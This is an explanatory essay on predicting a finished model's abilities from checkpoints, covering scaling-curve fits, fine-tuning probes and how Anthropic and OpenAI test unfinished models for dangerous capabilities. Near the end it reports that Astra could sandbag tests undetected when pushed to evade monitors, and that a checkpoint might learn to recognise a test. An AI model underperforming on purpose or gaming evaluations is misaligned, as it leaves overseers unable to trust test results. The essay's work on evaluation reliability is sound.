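Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its start to its ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 61% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The quick method leads 35% to 30% after 1,000 hours and is still slightly ahead after 4,000, but after 16,000 it trails 48% to 55%. A developer who kept only the leader at 4,000 hours would have dropped the method with the higher ceiling.

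Fitting a curve to each run can reveal this in advance, but only with enough data. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B. With B = 1, doubling both the total gain (A − R₀) and C_mid leaves this early part of the curve almost unchanged. An early fit therefore can't distinguish a run with a high ceiling from one that approaches a lower ceiling sooner.

The forecasts were good with longer runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an eight-billion-parameter model's training, leaving out the earliest phase, and the extended curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. They also found that some choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how fast the model learned, while others changed the ceiling on its performance. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer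 raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

These forecasts are for the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that how reliably similar curves predict performance later in training varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested. Training two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems also moved their scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. An accurate forecast for mathematics is therefore little help in predicting changes in other skills.

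### From loss to a particular skill

A developer with a good forecast of the final loss could try to forecast a particular skill from it, as researchers do, by plotting models' scores on a task against their loss and extending the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable trend in only 18 of them (39%). As the loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

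The trend in a task's results can also depend on how researchers measure performance. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. For some tasks, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text changed which training data looked better.

The 39% figure may understate how many skills are predictable in principle. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but it did show one in another study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. This check isn't possible for a skill on which every available model still scores at chance.

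### Fine-tuning a checkpoint to see what it could do

Brief extra training on a task, called fine-tuning, can reveal progress that a checkpoint's ordinary scores miss. *No Second Run* fine-tuned copies of many checkpoints on the same mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction data. The table shows average scores at the start and end of two periods in which the ordinary scores had almost levelled off.

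| Training tokens | Without fine-tuning | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 7.0 trillion | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion | 65.21 | 72.93 |

In the earlier period, the ordinary score fell slightly while the fine-tuned score rose by about 1.5 points. In the later period, the ordinary score rose by 0.6 points and the fine-tuned score by 2.4. The learning rate stayed constant throughout both periods, so learning rate decay cannot explain the gains. Someone who judged the model by its ordinary scores might have stopped training too soon.

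Fine-tuning also changed which checkpoints scored best. Among 13 checkpoints from the first stage of training, the one with the highest ordinary score ranked third after fine-tuning, and the one with the sixth-highest ranked first. The rank correlation between ordinary and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 for these checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because the ordinary scores average 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned scores average a different set of 13. The second set may test more skills that were still improving. The developers also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Because both columns are averages, they don't show which skills improved.

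*No Second Run* also proposes a measure of how readily a model learns from further training, called learning aptitude. The developers fine-tune a model on one type of task, test it at intervals and fit a straight line to its scores:

s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀)

Here N is the amount of fine-tuning data, N₀ the amount at the first test, b the score at that test and k the gain from each tenfold increase in data. Suppose one model has b = 50 and k = 5, and another has b = 44 and k = 10. The second starts 6 points lower but reaches a score of 60 with about 40 times the initial data, while the first needs 100 times. Their curves cross, so ranking them after very little fine-tuning would put the wrong model first. The developers have used this measure only to compare different models and leave its use on checkpoints from a single run to future work.

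Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to forecast when a particular skill would appear. They took checkpoints that scored close to chance on a task when given only a few examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the task, some of these checkpoints did better than chance, and more fine-tuning data brought the skill out in weaker checkpoints. The researchers described how the score depends on a checkpoint's pretraining loss L like this:

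score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at a floor of B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted the constants to the fine-tuned checkpoints and then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.20 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.05 with 500, and α is 1. For a prompt with five examples, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. If the developer expects the run to finish at 1.90, which is still above 1.82, the formula predicts that the skill will not appear without fine-tuning.

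Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four tasks on which the larger models eventually did better than chance. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the skill actually appeared. To see how early a forecast could succeed, they left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much computation as the most advanced checkpoint needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

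This is better evidence about individual skills than any forecast of an average, but it covers only four tasks and one family of models. An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a long stretch of training late in a run, when the loss falls slowly. The researchers made one forecast for a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. They predicted that LLaMA 2-style models would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this forecast, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

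Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out abilities a checkpoint already has or helps it learn new ones faster. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. The method needs training examples for the task, so a developer can use it only for skills that someone has already thought to test.

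## Testing the capabilities of a model still in training

A developer who misjudges an unfinished run may waste computing power or drop a good model. A mistake can do more harm when the test is for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. AI laboratories test for these abilities before release, and some of their published results come from an earlier checkpoint rather than the released model. If the checkpoint shows the ability, the laboratory can start preparing safeguards, but if it doesn't, the laboratory still has to work out whether the finished model would.

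### Anthropic's tests during training

Laboratories report their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside a model. Anthropic's newest covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Anthropic normally uses a card's opening section to explain which versions of a model it tested. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between this card's opening section and those of earlier cards.

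Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives the fullest account. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic writes that it generally tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. It judges the model's risk from both the abilities of the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshot.

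The biology tests are a partial exception. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of weapons knowledge by refusing to answer questions it could answer, so Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without this training. For Mythos 5.1, the experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model and the participants in other exercises with human testers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Several scores on the automated tests about known weapons also came from that snapshot, while the automated tests about novel weapons used the final version. A summary elsewhere in the card attributes all these results to the final snapshot, but the detailed account is more credible because it explains why Anthropic used the earlier one.

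Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative. If it was weaker than the final model, the human tests would have understated the final model's capabilities. Biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and sometimes less helpful. The finished models may compare the same way, or the snapshot may have lacked some late improvements. Anthropic notes that some weaknesses its testers found, such as presenting guesses as facts, may be worse in the helpful-only version.

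A small difference between versions of a model can move a score across a threshold. On an automated test of a long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, so a slightly weaker snapshot would have fallen short. Anthropic's decision would probably have been the same, because it already treated earlier models as able to give significant help with known weapons and applied the matching safeguards to this one.

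Tests during training also have a more immediate purpose, because laboratories use early versions of a model for their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes early signs in training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to check the model's behaviour before giving an early version to staff across the company. Staff began using that version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card. Testing only the final snapshot would have been too late to protect the company's own systems. Like the September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports results from the final snapshots by default.

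### OpenAI's current practice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a version from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff can use it more widely as a coding agent. The company encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors all work in which Astra models use tools.

OpenAI also acted before it was sure how capable the model would be. During development, it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities). It then tightened security and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new rules. The released model did reach that level. If OpenAI had assumed the model would stay below the threshold because there was no proof otherwise, the stricter controls would have come later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,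 published before the release, also said that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

### The case of o1

In December 2024, a dispute arose over which version of a model OpenAI had tested. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 5 December, reports results from more than one version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI tested the released version for harmful answers, resistance to attempts to get around its safeguards, and similar behaviour. It ran the Preparedness Framework tests, which cover hacking, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously, on a version called o1-near-final-checkpoint. It lists external red teaming, in which outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, under the same checkpoint, but also says these experts had access to various snapshots between October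 and early December.

On 19 December, two weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI added a passage explaining how the versions differed. Both had the same base model, but the later one had small improvements from post-training (the training that follows pretraining), including better following of instructions and requested formats. OpenAI determined that the earlier results still applied. The card does not cover a further improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December.

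In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objects that the card "was largely not testing o1". Mowshowitz also thought that o1 scored so poorly on many of the Preparedness tests that the results were not credible even for a weaker, earlier checkpoint. This second complaint is about elicitation (the prompting, tools or extra training used to bring out what a model can do), and it would stand even if OpenAI had run every test on the released version. Mowshowitz presumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had used the final o1, but according to OpenAI, METR had used an earlier checkpoint.

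The hacking tests are the best evidence that it mattered which version was tested. OpenAI gave the near-final o1 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred hacking puzzles. It solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and later versions of o1 were better at this than the near-final checkpoint. The released o1 may therefore have been better at these puzzles than the card suggests.

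This underestimate is possible but has not been documented. Documenting it would require giving both versions the same puzzles under the same conditions. Even then, a higher score for the later version would not show that the model had learned a new hacking skill late in training, because it might have had the skill all along and become better at using the tools or giving answers in the required form.

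OpenAI would also have had to underestimate o1's hacking ability by two levels for the error to stop the release. Its rules allowed it to deploy models rated medium or below. It rated o1 low for hacking, but medium overall because of the model's abilities in persuasion and weapons, so a medium rating for hacking would not have changed the overall rating.

METR's tests of o1 initially underestimated the model because of the test setup. METR gives models long tasks and connects them to tools through software called scaffolding. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffolding, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With this change, o1 did better than the best public model had done with simple scaffolding, and performed similarly to people given two hours per task.

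Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 used the tools incorrectly. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts and 70% of its failures are spurious. Its success rate without those faults could be from 40% to 82%, depending on how many of the affected attempts would have succeeded. With a range that wide, evaluators could easily miss the effect of the last few weeks of training. OpenAI described its Preparedness results as a lower bound on the risk.

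OpenAI relied much less on an unfinished version when testing a later model, o3-mini. According to the *o3-mini system card*, only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and all the other tests used the launched model. This largely answers the complaint about testing the wrong version, at least for tests that a computer can rerun quickly. Tests with people are slower and more expensive to repeat, which probably explains why both OpenAI and Anthropic have used earlier versions for them.

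### Rules on when to test

Some safety policies have scheduled tests during training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective computation (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests whenever effective computation more than doubled.

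Anthropic's policy combined the fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose the warning level is set at a sixth of the computation at which the laboratory expects the dangerous ability to appear. A model that falls just short of that level will have had at most four times as much computation by the next test, so it should still be below the dangerous level. The margin is larger than the interval so that the laboratory has time to respond.

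The argument works only if the laboratory can estimate how much computation the ability requires. Its weakness is easier to see within a single run. If every step uses the same amount of computation, the last fourfold increase begins when the run is only a quarter complete. A laboratory that tested only at that point and at the end would have no measurements in between. Even with a test at each doubling, the last interval would cover half the run, and skills that appear late, or all at once, could develop entirely within it.

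Anthropic has since revised the policy, now in its third version. In the September card, it says it is committed to evaluating models regularly against its risk thresholds, with attention to the trend across snapshots. This is more flexible than testing at a fixed multiple of computation, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether the tests were frequent enough.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and to run lighter tests throughout the model's life at trigger points they define, for example by elapsed time, training computation or stage of development. Anthropic lists the Code among the rules its compliance framework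 is meant to satisfy.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment and for tests that did not bring out everything the model could do. These are two of the main reasons a model's failure on a test at a checkpoint can mislead. But the Code sets no numerical margin, and developers choose and justify their own trigger points, so two laboratories could follow it with very different degrees of caution.

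A margin has to cover errors in measurement as well as later improvement. In the September card, Anthropic says one sign that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research is that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Whether or not he is right, the estimate is too uncertain to leave any margin for improvement after the test.

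### From a failed test to a finished model

Suppose a checkpoint fails a test and a laboratory concludes that the finished model will lack the ability. The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- If the model were ever going to have the ability, it would already have appeared by this point in training.
- The test was good enough to bring the ability out.
- The remaining training will add little.

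The laboratory always needs the assumption about the test, because if the test can miss the ability, the checkpoint may already have it. The laboratory also needs a reason to think the model won't acquire the ability later, and either of the other two assumptions could be enough. For example, if almost no training remains, it hardly matters when such abilities usually appear.

It is doubtful in general that the ability would already have appeared. In several experiments, networks did no better than chance at a skill for much of training and then mastered it. Language models also tend to learn multi-step tasks late, which is a particular concern because the dangerous tasks that laboratories test for have many steps. Anthropic, for example, describes producing a biological weapon as a long process, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks.

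On long tasks, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its success rate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. A model might therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding just by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so their figures will differ.

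The evidence about elicitation is better, but mostly discouraging. METR found with o1 that changing the scaffolding can reverse a comparison between models. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill in a checkpoint that scores near chance, and a safety-trained model may refuse questions it could answer. Scores can also be wrong because of simple errors. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

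A capable model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it did so in ordinary tests. It also means that as models become more capable, low scores become weaker evidence that they lack an ability, even if the tests stay the same.

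The assumption that the remaining training will add little was fairly plausible for the near-final o1, since the base model was fixed and OpenAI described the later changes as small. It would be much less plausible for a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. Learning-rate decay, new data and all of post-training would still be to come, and each can raise scores considerably.

The label "near-final" is too vague for an outsider to judge how far a test result is likely to carry over to the finished model. A laboratory could help by reporting how much training computation remained for the tested version, whether its learning rate had finished falling, and what kinds of data came afterwards. Small changes would still deserve attention if they affected a general skill that many tests rely on, such as following instructions.

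Repeated tests help when an ability improves gradually. If a model's success rate on a hacking test goes from 5% to 15% to 30% over three evenly spaced checkpoints, the laboratory has good reason to prepare for a higher score at the end. But if all three rates are 0%, the laboratory can't tell from them whether a sudden rise is coming. Scores on individual steps of the task may show progress earlier, provided the laboratory knows what the steps are. Mowshowitz raised a related doubt about the biology tests of Mythos 5.2, because the scores rise a little with each model and the method may not detect a sudden change in advance.

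Safety margins let a laboratory act without predicting when such a change will happen. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, but it still restricted access to the model's more advanced biology skills. If the test underestimated the model, the error would do less harm under this policy than under one that removed the restrictions whenever the model failed the test. However, legitimate researchers lose access to abilities that may not have been dangerous.

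The most direct solution is to test the release candidate, so that testers don't have to guess what later training will add to it. But a poor test can still underestimate the model. If the scaffolding prevented a checkpoint from using its tools, it may do the same to the finished model, and testers may then wrongly take the second low score as confirmation of the first. A retest should therefore include any better prompts, tools or fine-tuning that the testers have found since the first attempt.

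When repeating the human tests would take too long, a laboratory can run the automated tests on both versions of the model. If the automated scores clearly rise, that is a reason to repeat the human tests too. If the scores are similar, the older human results are more credible, especially if the scores are similar for each skill and not only on average. But a skill that only the human tests measured might still have changed.

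### When the test also picks the checkpoint

A different problem, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist, is that using a test to choose among checkpoints weakens that test as evidence. Suppose a laboratory has ten checkpoints that would each give a harmful answer to 5% of prompts. It tests each one on a separate sample of 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers. The results will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten rates will on average be just under 3%. The laboratory would then report little more than half the true rate, even though each test was fair.

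Real differences between checkpoints can mislead as well. One checkpoint may do best because it has learned to recognise the test or to avoid the kinds of request in it. Choosing that checkpoint would then yield a model that behaves better on the test but no better elsewhere. The same problem arises with a test of dangerous abilities if a laboratory keeps trying checkpoints until one scores low enough to release.

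The objection is weaker when a laboratory uses the test only to follow progress. If it tests ten checkpoints, reports all ten results and releases the last checkpoint as planned, it has not selected a lucky score. If it does use the test to choose a checkpoint, it can estimate that checkpoint's true rate by testing it again on new prompts. In the example, the expected rate on the new prompts would be 5%.

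The new test should also differ in kind from the old one, since new prompts of the same type would not reveal a model that had learned to recognise that type. OpenAI took steps in this direction with Astra, though not in response to nostalgebraist. It identified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It also took half of its fixed set of prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards from an attacking model whose prompts it had not used in training. These measures mainly protect against training on the test. They protect against selection only if the laboratory doesn't use the results to choose a checkpoint.
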